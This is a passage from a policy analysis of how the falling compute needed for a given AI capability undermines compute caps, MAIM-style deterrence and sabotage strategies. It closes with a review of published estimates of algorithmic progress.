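The performance effect preserves the ratio of compute between two projects, but not necessarily the difference in their capabilities. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that diminishing returns will make the models of small developers ("meek models") nearly as good as the best ones.

They measure models by loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text. They relate it to effective compute C with this scaling law, based on earlier experiments:

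loss = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

Under this formula, no amount of compute can bring the loss below 1.7. The project with 10^24 FLOP reaches a loss of about 1.904 and the project with 10^26 reaches 1.800, a difference of 0.104. A tenfold gain in efficiency reduces the difference to 0.073, and a thousandfold gain reduces it to 0.036. The difference shrinks because both losses are approaching 1.7, even though the large project still has a hundred times as much compute.

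Growing a developer's budget only postpones the point at which its lead in loss starts to shrink. In the paper's main example, two developers start with $1,000 each. One keeps its budget fixed while the other increases its budget about 3.6x a year. The gap in loss widens for a little over three years and then narrows, even though the gap in spending continues to grow exponentially. Under an older scaling law, the gap in loss takes about ten years to start narrowing.

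Small differences in loss may still matter a great deal. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step of a task right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task 36% of the time, while a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes it only 12% of the time. Gundlach and colleagues find that large developers keep their lead for longer on tasks with more steps. They are also unsure whether their conclusion applies to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which can teach a model things that aren't in human text. This is a serious limitation, because those methods are now an important part of frontier training.

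Their own evidence is mixed. The best models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens (the chunks of text that models process) were catching up with the best models overall on a test of knowledge and reasoning. That comparison concerns the cost of running models; for training, they had to use the number of weights as a rough stand-in for compute, and the gap seemed constant or growing. They call these data inconclusive.

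The value of a small lead also depends on the type of competition. Pilz and colleagues accept that leaders' advantage shrinks if performance approaches a ceiling, but point out that a slight edge can decide the outcome of a zero-sum contest. Gundlach and colleagues make a similar exception for adversarial settings. A struggle between states for military dominance could be such a contest. Defending against a pathogen is different because the defender gains little from having a slightly better model than the attacker.

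### Using the lead to prepare

If small projects eventually reach dangerous capabilities, the large projects' lead is useful because it gives warning. Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors. They want leading developers to test their models for such capabilities and tell governments what they find. Governments could then restrict other things an attacker needs, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Leading developers could use their better models for defence, for example to find software vulnerabilities before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. Even when their models are no better than an attacker's, these developers can run many more copies.

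Sastry and colleagues have a similar plan. They expect "ungovernable" compute to become sufficient for more and more risky capabilities, and want society to build defences in time, using the more powerful compute it can still govern.

The critical period may be shorter than the lag formula suggests, because the lag begins when the large project trains the model. Pilz and colleagues warn that developers may not notice a dangerous capability until the model is widely available. Suppose it takes 18 months from the end of training to discover the capability and build a defence. With a compute ratio of 100, the defence is ready 2.7 years early if requirements fall 3x a year, but more than four months late if they fall 60x a year.

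Some dangers also favour the attacker so heavily that more time or better models may not help. A very capable protein predictor might fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a slightly weaker predictor. Even a defence that works may require access to sensitive networks or monitoring of private messages, which people might refuse to accept. If the leading models are hard to control, using them for defence is also risky.

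The lead also gives less protection against other states than against individuals, because a state can train models much closer to the frontier. If the leading project has 10 times as much compute as a state, the state lags by 2.1 years when compute requirements fall 3x a year, and by less than seven months when they fall 60x a year. This weakens the argument as support for treaties between great powers, where the likely violator is a state.

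Heim and Pilz say that overseeing large developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". They also want governments to prepare ways to slow the spread of capabilities that strongly favour attackers, including tighter control over access to compute.

### What happens if governments stop the frontier

The large projects stay ahead because they keep developing more capable models. This suits a policy of oversight, in which governments let developers continue but test their models and prepare for what comes next. Each new capability then appears first at a site that governments already watch. A treaty that halts frontier development removes this advantage because the large projects stop advancing.

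The two effects that Pilz and colleagues describe have clear implications for a permanent cap on training, though their paper doesn't analyze one. The draft by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 10^24 FLOP. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s can perform 3.4×10^24 FLOP in 100 days. If its operators use the same algorithms as everyone else, their next model will be more capable than any new model that developers could legally train. With the compute needed for a given capability falling 3x a year, they would be about 1.1 years ahead. The hidden cluster, which would draw 1.4 MW, would then be the world's leading active project.

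If the coalition lowers its compute limit to keep legal projects at the same capability as algorithms improve, the hidden project gets further ahead of them.

The coalition would still have the models trained before the cap. Scher and colleagues want to preserve access to existing beneficial applications, and governments could presumably also use old models for defence. If the best of these took 10^26 FLOP to train, the hidden cluster would match it after about three years with compute requirements falling 3x a year, or ten months at 60x a year. Large projects renew their lead with each new model when development continues, but under a cap nobody would replace the existing lead once it ran out, unless the coalition exempted a supervised project of its own.

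Pilz and colleagues come closest to this point in their 2023 version, where they discuss a coordinated pause among leading developers. They think a pause probably works only while few actors have access to the dangerous capability. During a long pause, the access effect would gradually let more actors build dangerous models. Preventing this might require global coordination and strict oversight of compute, and even then full control might be impossible. They also note that the gap could narrow if leading developers put safety ahead of capability.

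Sabotage has the same weakness if it stops only the projects that rivals can see. The hidden project in this example is far behind when the leading projects stop, but it has the whole length of the halt to catch up.

A halt might also slow the hidden project down. Sastry and colleagues note that compute is arguably a major driver of algorithmic progress, because more compute lets researchers test more designs and see effects that appear only at scale. If large experiments end, fewer new methods will leak. The draft treaty also restricts dangerous research directly. If these measures reduced the yearly gain from algorithmic progress from 3x to 1.5x, the hidden cluster would take more than eight years to match the old frontier instead of three.

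## The view that deterrence can hold without counting compute

A hidden project can catch up during a halt only if nobody discovers it. Supporters of MAIM expect rival states to spy on AI developers as well as watch their buildings, and want those states to react to what a project is doing, however many chips it uses. If this works, falling compute requirements harm deterrence less than they harm a treaty with a fixed compute limit.

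Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang devote only one sentence to falling requirements, which suggests automated inspections for the far future. But Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain that MAIM is meant to hold off destabilising projects "for some years", until states can move to a regime they can verify better. MAIM could therefore succeed even if projects eventually became too small to find, as long as states had built the better regime by then. If requirements fall 3x a year, the example project takes about 4.5 years to fit on 1,000 H100s, which is arguably enough time, but at 60x a year it takes 1.2 years, which is probably too short.

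### Intelligence recursion as the trigger

Hendrycks and Khoja most want states to watch for intelligence recursion. They think sabotage is clearly justified if a rival state starts a recursion with a huge fleet of AI systems.

Fully autonomous AI research is the same activity on 10,000 chips as on 100,000, so a trigger based on it doesn't become outdated as algorithms improve. A limit of 10^24 FLOP, by contrast, permits more capable models every year.

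Recursion may be hard to recognise, though. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish it from today's AI-assisted research, but a developer could move gradually from assisted research to recursion as its staff approve fewer experiments and check fewer results. A rival that treats recursion as the trigger for acting would have to know how much of the work people still do. Satellite images can't show this, so the rival would need access to the developer's staff or computers.

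Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that the United States would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows how destructive the attack would have to be, but rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. States could also clarify their intentions through regular talks. If the talks failed, a small act of sabotage would warn the developer that it had gone too far.

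This is a good answer to critics who say nobody has defined the line, but it does little to solve the problem of detection. The US government would immediately notice a cyberattack that took down the power grid, whereas a state that starts an intelligence recursion in a small, secret facility can hope to go undiscovered. Such a state will discount even a clear threat by the chance that nobody finds the facility.

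Rivals also have to notice a recursion in time to sabotage it. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis of MIRI argues that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. They answer that most projections have the process taking months to years, which they consider plenty of time for sabotage.

Whether a rival has enough time to stop a recursion depends on how quickly it can notice the recursion, convince its leaders and act. MIRI points out that a state may have to try milder forms of sabotage first, because it doesn't know whether they will be enough. Suppose a recursion takes 12 months. If a rival needs three months to notice it, two to confirm it and two for each attempt at sabotage, it has time for three attempts. If the project is smaller and spies take seven months to notice it, the rival has time for only one. If the recursion takes six months, even a rival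 that notices after three months doesn't have time to complete an attempt.

Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that states could agree on earlier lines with a wider safety margin if recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence. They say enforcing these finer restrictions requires transparency and verification. If the earlier line is a limit on training, the scheme starts to look like a treaty, and falling compute requirements cause the same problems as before.

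A recursion would probably also lower the compute requirement while it was under way. In the scenario that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe, ten years of AI development happen in one. Ten years of algorithmic progress at 3x a year would reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about 59,000, which would shrink the example project from 146,000 H100s to three. This is an extreme extrapolation, because diminishing returns or a shortage of chips for experiments might slow progress. But even five years' worth of progress would reduce the project to about 600 chips. If a rival waited for better evidence, the project could by then no longer need its original site.

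### What spies can learn

Hendrycks and Khoja are optimistic about espionage. They argue that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology even when little is at stake, so they don't need to believe in superintelligence to start spying on AI projects. They also describe security at most AI laboratories as "remarkably lax". Wildeford and Delaney, who are otherwise sceptical of MAIM, agree that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to.

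A spy who can copy a model's weights can presumably also read about the methods behind it. A rival could therefore use espionage to learn how efficient a developer's methods are, which it could never learn by measuring data centers. Better algorithms need not make well-known developers much harder to assess.

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states would learn enough. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that MAIM relies too heavily on observing compute, chips and data centres. He accepts that states should watch these, and notes that the MAIM proposal also mentions the professional activities of AI scientists. But he thinks new algorithms, new architectures (the basic designs of models) and ways of learning from less data could matter just as much, and a state might make a decisive advance in any of them without buying any chips.

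Arnold's main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model needed far less infrastructure than comparable American models. He quotes a report in *The Cipher Brief* that senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. According to the report, this suggested that US intelligence agencies had not gone beyond initial research to warn them of what DeepSeek had accomplished.

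The DeepSeek case suggests that governments can know about a laboratory and still misjudge its methods. That counts against relying on espionage today, though agencies that took superintelligence seriously would presumably assign more people to it. The case doesn't show that a state could hide an intelligence recursion, because R1 wasn't one and DeepSeek wasn't a secret project.

Arnold also expects development to be spread across many laboratories and sites. He counts at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, with more in allied countries. US agencies probably have a harder time detecting rival projects than Chinese agencies do, because China's government has fewer restrictions on domestic counterintelligence and close ties to the leading companies. Chinese developers release many of their models openly, which reveals something about their progress, but a state that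 feared sabotage could withhold its best models and spread false information to make itself look less advanced.

A small project is probably harder to infiltrate than a large one because it has fewer staff and suppliers. It still needs capable researchers, and their colleagues elsewhere might notice if they stopped publishing or changed jobs. The number of people needed may not fall as quickly as the number of chips, so espionage may keep working for some time after satellite surveillance stops working. But if AI systems take over the research, the project will also need fewer people.

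### Missed alarms and false alarms

A state can overlook a dangerous project (a missed alarm) or mistake something harmless for one (a false alarm). Arnold imagines a missed alarm in which US agencies overlook a powerful new architecture in China, which then reaches superintelligence first. In a false alarm, American officials might see China stockpiling advanced chips and order sabotage, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service.

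Smaller projects make both errors harder to avoid, because a state has to search among more sites. Suppose one of the world's data centres houses a secret project, and a rival's analysts have a 90% chance of flagging it and a 5% chance of flagging any innocent site they examine. (These rates are invented.) If the project needs more than 100 MW, there are about 140 candidate sites, on the early-2024 estimate that Sastry and colleagues cite. The analysts should expect about seven false alarms, and any given alarm has an 11% chance of being real. If the project needs only 10 MW, there are about 500 candidates, on the estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite. The analysts should expect about 25 false alarms, and the chance that any given alarm is real falls to 3.5%.

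Whether a state should act on such an alarm depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, M the cost of failing to stop a real project and F the cost of attacking an innocent site. If an attack on a real project always works and costs nothing, the state should attack when:

p × M > (1 − p) × F

If missing a real project is ten times as bad as attacking an innocent site, the state should attack when p is above about 9%. It would act on an alarm about a 100 MW site but not on one about a 10 MW site, so a small project could go ahead even after analysts flagged it. If missing a project is a hundred times as bad, the state should attack when p is above 1%. It would then attack in both cases, and more than 96% of its attacks on the smaller sites would hit innocent ones.

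A defender of MAIM could fairly object that no government would bomb a building because of one weak signal. With evidence from spies, analysts might flag far fewer innocent sites. They would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to 1.4% to be as confident about a 10 MW site as about a 100 MW one. This seems achievable where a state has good human sources, but much less so where it has none.

Time pressure makes matters worse. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects to be attacked as soon as it looks close to superintelligence, and so has a reason to attack first. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also warns that great powers have sometimes started preventive wars when they feared a rival's rise. Hendrycks and Khoja share the concern, and think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its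 rivals' projects or stealing their models.

### Whether every race has the same problem

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Arnold that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely in any race to superintelligence, and that states would be tempted to sabotage one another even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They argue that MAIM reduces the danger by encouraging states to discuss what they would not tolerate, escalate in steps and let one another verify what they are doing.

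MAIM's defenders are right that abandoning it would not make AI projects any easier to detect. If the alternative is a race with no agreed limits, the difficulty of detection is a weak reason to reject their proposals. But showing that MAIM is better than such a race doesn't establish that it would work. A state deters a rival only if the rival expects its project to be detected, and this expectation weakens as projects need less compute.

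Proponents of this view still rely partly on size when they argue that sabotage is feasible. They cite the difficulty of putting large data centres underground, the laboratories' poor security, and the ability of powerful states to block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. A project that needs a hundredth as many chips is easier to put underground and may be able to run on chips its owners already have. The argument about poor security would be largely unaffected, but a state can improve its security.

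Verification might fill the gap. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a companion post to *Superintelligence Strategy*, suggests that states could use their ability to sabotage one another's projects as leverage to demand transparency. This leverage works best on projects that the other side has already found. A state could let inspectors confirm that its declared sites follow the rules while keeping an undeclared cluster elsewhere.

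Arnold adds that the automated inspection tools don't exist yet and might arrive too late. Human inspectors could start sooner. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, an essay published by AI Frontiers, proposes giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies instead of waiting for futuristic technology. Auditors who could read a company's internal research would learn about efficiency gains that counting chips doesn't reveal, but only at companies that governments knew about.

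MAIM is also mainly a policy for dealing with powerful states. For rogue states and non-state actors such as terrorists, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes keeping large amounts of compute out of their hands. Falling requirements directly weaken this part of the strategy, because governments have to withhold smaller amounts every year.

More talks and inspections would help where states are watching known developers, so the reply answers Arnold in those cases, but it doesn't address the point about efficiency when a project is undeclared.

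### How much delay an attack could buy

Suppose that rivals do find the project. How much time would a physical attack gain?

One quantitative model estimates how much losing hardware in an attack would delay the United States or China in reaching an AI milestone, such as superintelligence. It starts with the effective compute needed for the milestone. It then forecasts how much hardware each country will have, using a projection of global compute growth by the forecaster Romeo Dean and data from Epoch AI on existing clusters. China's share of the world's AI compute starts at about 14% and falls to 9% by the time of the attack, because the model assumes that governments will partly suppress smuggling and remote access to chips. A model of software progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is used to estimate how much algorithms improve as compute grows. Finally, the model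 removes some of the country's hardware and calculates how much later it reaches the milestone.

A single attack on existing chips achieves little, even if it destroys 90% of them, because so many more are on the way. Suppose a state has 100,000 chips and expects to have 400,000 a year later. If an attack destroys 90,000 but the other 300,000 arrive on schedule, the state ends the year with 310,000, or 78% of what it had planned. With algorithms improving 3x a year, and ignoring any lost research, it would be only about five weeks behind.

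Attacking chip production instead gives a maximum delay nearly ten times as long. But this works best early, when governments have the least evidence that anyone is close to superintelligence. By the time the evidence is strong, the defender has already installed most of the chips it needs. Attacking both existing chips and production doesn't raise the maximum delay much, but it stays effective for longer. The most effective option is a sustained campaign, modeled as the destruction of 90% of existing chips and then 90% of new ones every month.

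In the model, physical attacks delay the defender by roughly one to five years. If the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence, the delay is at most three years in every scenario. These results assume that the defender keeps racing and paying for new data centres. In practice, private investors might refuse to fund data centres that could also be attacked, and the government would then have to replace their money or accept a longer delay.

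The defender can also recover by pooling the chips it has left. The model assumes that a government could hand 90% of the surviving chips, and 90% of all new ones, to its leading company. The company would use them only for AI research and development. It would stop serving customers, a task that initially takes 37% of its frontier compute in the model. This almost cancels the effect of a combined attack on chips and production.

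A weaker attack could even help the leading project. Suppose the leading company has a quarter of its country's chips. If an attack destroys half the country's chips and the government then gives the company 90% of the rest, the company ends up with 45% of the original total, or 1.8 times its original number of chips. If the attack destroys 90% of the country's chips, the company ends up with 9% of the original total, so it loses 64% of its chips while the country as a whole loses 90%. In the model, some attacks limited to chip production backfire in the same way.

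### Why destroyed chips do not undo algorithmic progress

A developer that loses its data centre still has its researchers' knowledge. It can keep copies of its code and training data elsewhere, and other laboratories continue to publish. It therefore resumes work with fewer chips but the same algorithms, and each later improvement to the algorithms lets those chips do more.

Suppose the example project is about to start its 100-day run on 146,000 H100s when an attack destroys 90% of them. The developer can't replace or pool any chips, so it has 14,600 left. It could wait until algorithms are ten times as efficient and then train for 100 days, or start earlier and accept a longer run. With no algorithmic progress, the surviving chips would finish the run in 1,000 days, about 2.5 years later than planned.

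The table compares the delay if the developer insists on a 100-day run with the delay on its fastest schedule.

| Algorithmic progress after the attack | Delay with a 100-day run | Delay on the fastest schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x a year | 5.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 3x a year | 2.1 years | 1.6 years |
| 6x a year | 1.3 years | 1.2 years |
| 16x a year | 0.8 years | 0.8 years |
| 60x a year | 0.6 years | 0.6 years |

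If compute requirements fall 3x a year, the fastest schedule is to wait about a year and then train for 11 months. A long run gives rivals more time to find the surviving chips and attack again, so a cautious developer might prefer to wait.

This example is much simpler than the strike-delay model, but the results of both depend on how much software progress is assumed to need compute. If software improves quickly regardless of how many chips survive, an attack delays the project by months. The delay is longer if researchers need large experiments to find better algorithms, because the attack then slows software progress too. The strike-delay model includes this slowdown by tying algorithmic progress to compute. Its estimate of one to five years would be too long if AI systems could keep improving algorithms with few chips, and too short if progress depends on large experiments more than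 the model assumes.

The model's use of effective compute also assumes that efficiency gains help at every scale. If the best methods work well only on very large clusters, a developer left with a tenth of its chips loses more than nine-tenths of its effective compute, and the attack causes a longer delay.

An attack also makes the next detection harder. If it delays the example project by two years while requirements fall 3x a year, the developer needs only 23 MW instead of 205 MW when it resumes. The attacked state also has strong reason to put the smaller project underground or spread its chips over several protected sites, and to screen its staff more carefully.

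A state attacking a second time would therefore have to find a smaller and better-hidden project, and if it succeeded it might again gain only a few years. This is less of a problem if states use the first delay to negotiate, as Hendrycks and Khoja hope. They see deterrence as a natural route to cooperation, because states may prefer mutual inspections to an uncontrolled race. The threat of sabotage could well lead states to cooperate, but carrying it out would make negotiations harder, because a state that had just lost most of its data centres would look for ways to hide the next ones.

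## How fast the compute needed for a given capability has fallen

The example project would fit on 1,000 H100s after 4.5 years if compute requirements fell 3x a year, and after 1.2 years if they fell 60x a year. Barnett cites three sources for that range, one covering language models up to 2023 and two more recent ones. The figures differ partly because the data are poor and partly because the sources measure different things.

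To measure the fall, researchers choose a level of performance and work out how much training compute developers needed to reach it at different dates. Some report a yearly factor and others a halving time, which is the number of months in which the requirement halves:

yearly factor = 2^(12 ÷ halving time in months)

A halving time of 12 months corresponds to 2x a year, six months to 4x, and two months to 64x.

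### Image recognition

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained open-source versions of later models and recorded how much compute each needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, the best image classifier of 2012. A 2014 model needed 4.3 times less compute than AlexNet, a 2017 model 21 times less and a 2019 model 44 times less. The requirement therefore halved about every 16 months, falling by a factor of 1.7 a year. Over the same seven years, Moore's law (the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years) would have cut the cost of the training by a factor of 11.

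Part of the 44x gain arose because AlexNet was trained for longer than it needed to be. If its developers had stopped after 62 passes through the training photographs, Hernandez and Brown would have measured a gain of 30x. Later estimates have the same weakness, because the first developer to reach a capability often uses more compute than necessary.

OpenAI, which published the study, found faster gains on other tasks over shorter periods. In translation, a new design beat a three-year-old one with 61 times less compute, a fall of about 4x a year. For the board game Go, the compute needed fell eightfold in one year. For the video game Dota 2, it fell fivefold in three months, a rate that would reach 625x if it continued for a year. OpenAI warned that it had only a few data points and didn't know whether the trends would hold for other tasks.

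The result also depends on the level of performance researchers choose as a target. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, an easy target makes better methods look unimportant, since developers could have reached it early on just by using more compute. With a hard target, better methods seem to explain nearly all the progress, because the old methods might have needed an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach it.

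*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) fitted a statistical model to the performance of image classifiers instead of relying on one threshold. It estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved every nine months, which is a fall of about 2.5x a year. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time ran from 4 to 25 months, or from 8x to 1.4x a year.

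### Language models up to 2023

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar method to 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023. It measured performance by loss on Wikipedia articles and another standard collection of text.

A 2023 model predicts text better than a 2013 model partly because it is much larger. To separate scale from method, the authors started with a scaling law that relates loss L to the number of weights N and the amount of training text D:

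L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

E is the loss that remains however large the model and its training text become. The paper mostly leaves E out because its data couldn't determine it. A, B, α and β are constants estimated from the data. The formula describes how loss changes when a developer scales up without changing methods.

The authors then replaced N and D with "effective" amounts that grow with the calendar, even if the physical amounts stay the same:

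effective N = N × e^(a × years)

effective D = D × e^(b × years)

If two models have the same number of weights (N) and the same amount of training text (D), but the later one has a lower loss, the difference shows up in a and b. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so reductions in the two multiply. If better methods halve both the weights and the text needed every 16 months, they halve the compute needed every eight months.

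"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimates, using its preferred formula, that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a fall of 2.7x a year (1.8x to 6.3x), which later writers usually round to 3x.

The interval is wide partly because developers adopted better methods and bigger clusters at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. The data were also sparse before 2017, many papers left out the model's size, and researchers measured loss in slightly different ways.

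The choice of formula adds further uncertainty. Pooling the ten versions that best predicted held-out data, out of about 90 tried, gave a halving time of 7.8 months. But it widened the interval to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, which means the compute needed falls by 1.6x to 256x a year. The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any date. Epoch AI calls this assumption clearly false, and reports an argument by Parker Whitfill that progress could be as much as nine times slower than such a model estimates.

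A single invention can account for a large share of the progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, reduced the compute requirement about sevenfold, with an interval of 3x to 46x. That equals about two years of progress at their central estimate of the rate of progress.

The authors extrapolated their estimates over 2014 to 2023 and got a total compute saving of about 22,000x, but they saw no saving of even 10,000x in their data. They caution that their results don't show that someone could train an extremely small model to match a much larger one, because some methods may help only at large scale.

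### Combining many tests into one scale

A government probably cares more about whether a model can write software or solve scientific problems than about how well it predicts Wikipedia text. Standard tests of such skills, called benchmarks, come closer to measuring what a government cares about. But models often reach the top score on a benchmark within a year or two, so no single benchmark can be used to measure progress over a long period.

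Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a score depends on the difference between a model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because many models took several of the same tests, the authors could compare models that had no test in common. On their scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

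They then related capability to training compute F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k measures how much capability a developer gains from extra compute without changing its methods, and b measures the quality of those methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb ÷ k).

To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that a single developer built with the same methods and data. They had enough data for just three families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, excluding those they knew to be distilled, b rose by 0.297 a year. By this estimate, the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

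A small change in k, which measures how much capability extra compute adds, changes the estimate a lot. If k is low, better methods must explain more of the progress. The Llama 2 family implies that the compute needed for a given capability falls by 4x a year, and the Llama 3.1 family implies 20x. With the statistical uncertainty within each family included, the range is 1x to 50x.

Estimating k from all models together lowered the rate to 2.7x. The paper suggests that this approach understates progress, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the estimate credits some of the methods' benefit to compute. A simple regression on compute and release date gave 20x.

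As a check, they also looked directly for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute. They divided the capability scale into overlapping bands 0.3 units wide. In each band, they started with the first model whose compute they knew, picked out each later model that used less compute than all those before it, and fitted a trend line if at least three models qualified. Across the ten bands, the compute needed fell by between 2x and 400x a year, with a median of about 10x.

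The paper treats this check as less reliable than its main method. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly, and used about a fifth as much training compute. A line through those two models would imply that compute requirements fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, every year. The comparison shows only that two companies used very different amounts of compute to get similar results.

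### Measuring how quickly others catch up

MIRI trusts the direct approach more, pointing out that the main *Rosetta Stone* estimate depends on 12 Llama models, while the direct check uses more. MIRI's own estimate combines Epoch AI's figures for training compute with scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several score levels, MIRI drew a trend line through the models released between 2023 and 2025 that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model.

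The median of these lines is 16x a year. The 60x figure is an average taken on a logarithmic scale, with weights that MIRI chose by judgement.

The average depends heavily on one score level. At a score of 45, the trend line falls by a factor of about 30,000 a year, while most of the others fall by between 8x and 26x. The average drops from 57x to about 25x if that level is removed and MIRI's other weights are unchanged. The line for that level starts with Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level and which MIRI believes used much less compute. MIRI acknowledges that training methods did not become ten times better in that week.

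A commenter on MIRI's post suggested that the results came mainly from Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, two models widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When MIRI repeated the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 60x to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. The commenter then withdrew the claim. The median is therefore fairly robust to the removal of individual models, but the weighted average is not.

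As a separate check, MIRI compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. That rate is equivalent to a fall of about 40x a year. But the newer model writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, and MIRI notes that it costs more to run than the older one. Before the final stages of training, the two models were about equally capable.

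Errors in the compute figures could also inflate the result. The method selects the models with the lowest compute, so one badly underestimated figure can set the trend, while an overestimate usually has no effect. MIRI found and corrected several such errors, which had pushed an early version of its estimate to 200x.

Based on all this and the earlier literature, MIRI expects the compute needed to fall about 20x a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2x and 200x. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 after about 3.8×10^24 FLOP of training. MIRI also predicted that a year later, some developer would reach 65 with a twentieth of that compute. The critic predicted about a thirteenth, so they disagreed much less than the gap between 3x and 60x suggests.

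### Estimates from 2026

The "Ho, 2026" that Barnett cites is the essay on AI progress that Anson Ho wrote for Epoch AI. Ho, who is also the first author of the 2024 study and the *Rosetta Stone* paper, reviewed existing estimates rather than making a new measurement. His best guess, which he says might change "depending on the day", is 10x a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2x and 50x. The estimate includes post-training, the later stages of training that teach a model to follow instructions or reason.

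As evidence that compute requirements have fallen, Ho cites OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on a test of general knowledge. By comparing this gain with the gain that earlier GPT models got from extra compute, he estimates that the compute needed for a given capability has fallen by a factor of 2 to 5 a year.

Other recent publications still use lower numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2x to 6x a year, citing a 2024 study. That range nearly matches the confidence interval in the 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, whose data end in 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists Epoch AI's eight-month halving time alongside two similar figures: a 2025 guess of about 4x a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a figure of about 3x a year based on the falling price of running models.

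The agreement between these figures is less impressive than it looks, because the eight-month estimate concerns text prediction, Amodei's is an informal guess, and the third concerns inference, not training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the inference figure more precisely, finding that for models with public weights, the price of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions fell 3.22x a year after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, with a 90% interval of 1.54x to 6.75x. MIRI treats inference prices as weak evidence that training efficiency is improving more slowly than its own analysis suggests.

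*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates improvements that all developers share from those that individual companies keep to themselves. It estimates that shared improvements raised efficiency by a factor of 7.5 in total, while the compute used at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold. The compute needed for a given capability differed by up to 61x between developers. If these estimates are right, a model that matches a rival with a tenth of the compute may reflect its developer's better private methods rather than a tenfold improvement across the whole field since the rival's model came out.

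### Why the estimates differ

Catch-up progress and frontier progress are different quantities. Researchers measure catch-up progress by comparing an existing model with later models that matched it. Frontier progress is how much new methods improve the best models. Measuring it requires knowing how much compute the old methods would have needed to produce a model as good as today's best. Nobody has trained such a model with the old methods, so researchers have to extrapolate from smaller ones.

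Catch-up can be faster because later developers already know that the approach works. They may also know how the first developer did it, and can use its model to produce training data. But if extra compute helps less and less at the frontier, a better method there may be worth a very large amount of compute. The catch-up rate therefore isn't simply a faster version of the frontier rate.

Benchmark scores may also improve faster than loss because developers can train for particular tests. Ho and colleagues looked for this in the *Rosetta Stone* data by comparing tests that leading companies report in their announcements with tests that they don't. Models seemed 0.12 units more capable on the reported tests, but this could easily have been chance. With the paper's average k, 0.12 units corresponds to about a twofold difference in compute, which would matter little over several years but could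 distort a comparison between models released a few months apart. Test questions that leak into the training data would have a similar effect.

Better data probably explains much of the rest. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart. At 10x a year, V3's methods should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two models' designs aren't that different. Over that period, developers moved from largely unfiltered web pages to carefully selected and often AI-written text, and they now spend billions of dollars on data. None of the main estimates separates better data from better algorithms. They also don't properly account for gains that depend on the scale of training, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that this makes the usual formula misspecified.

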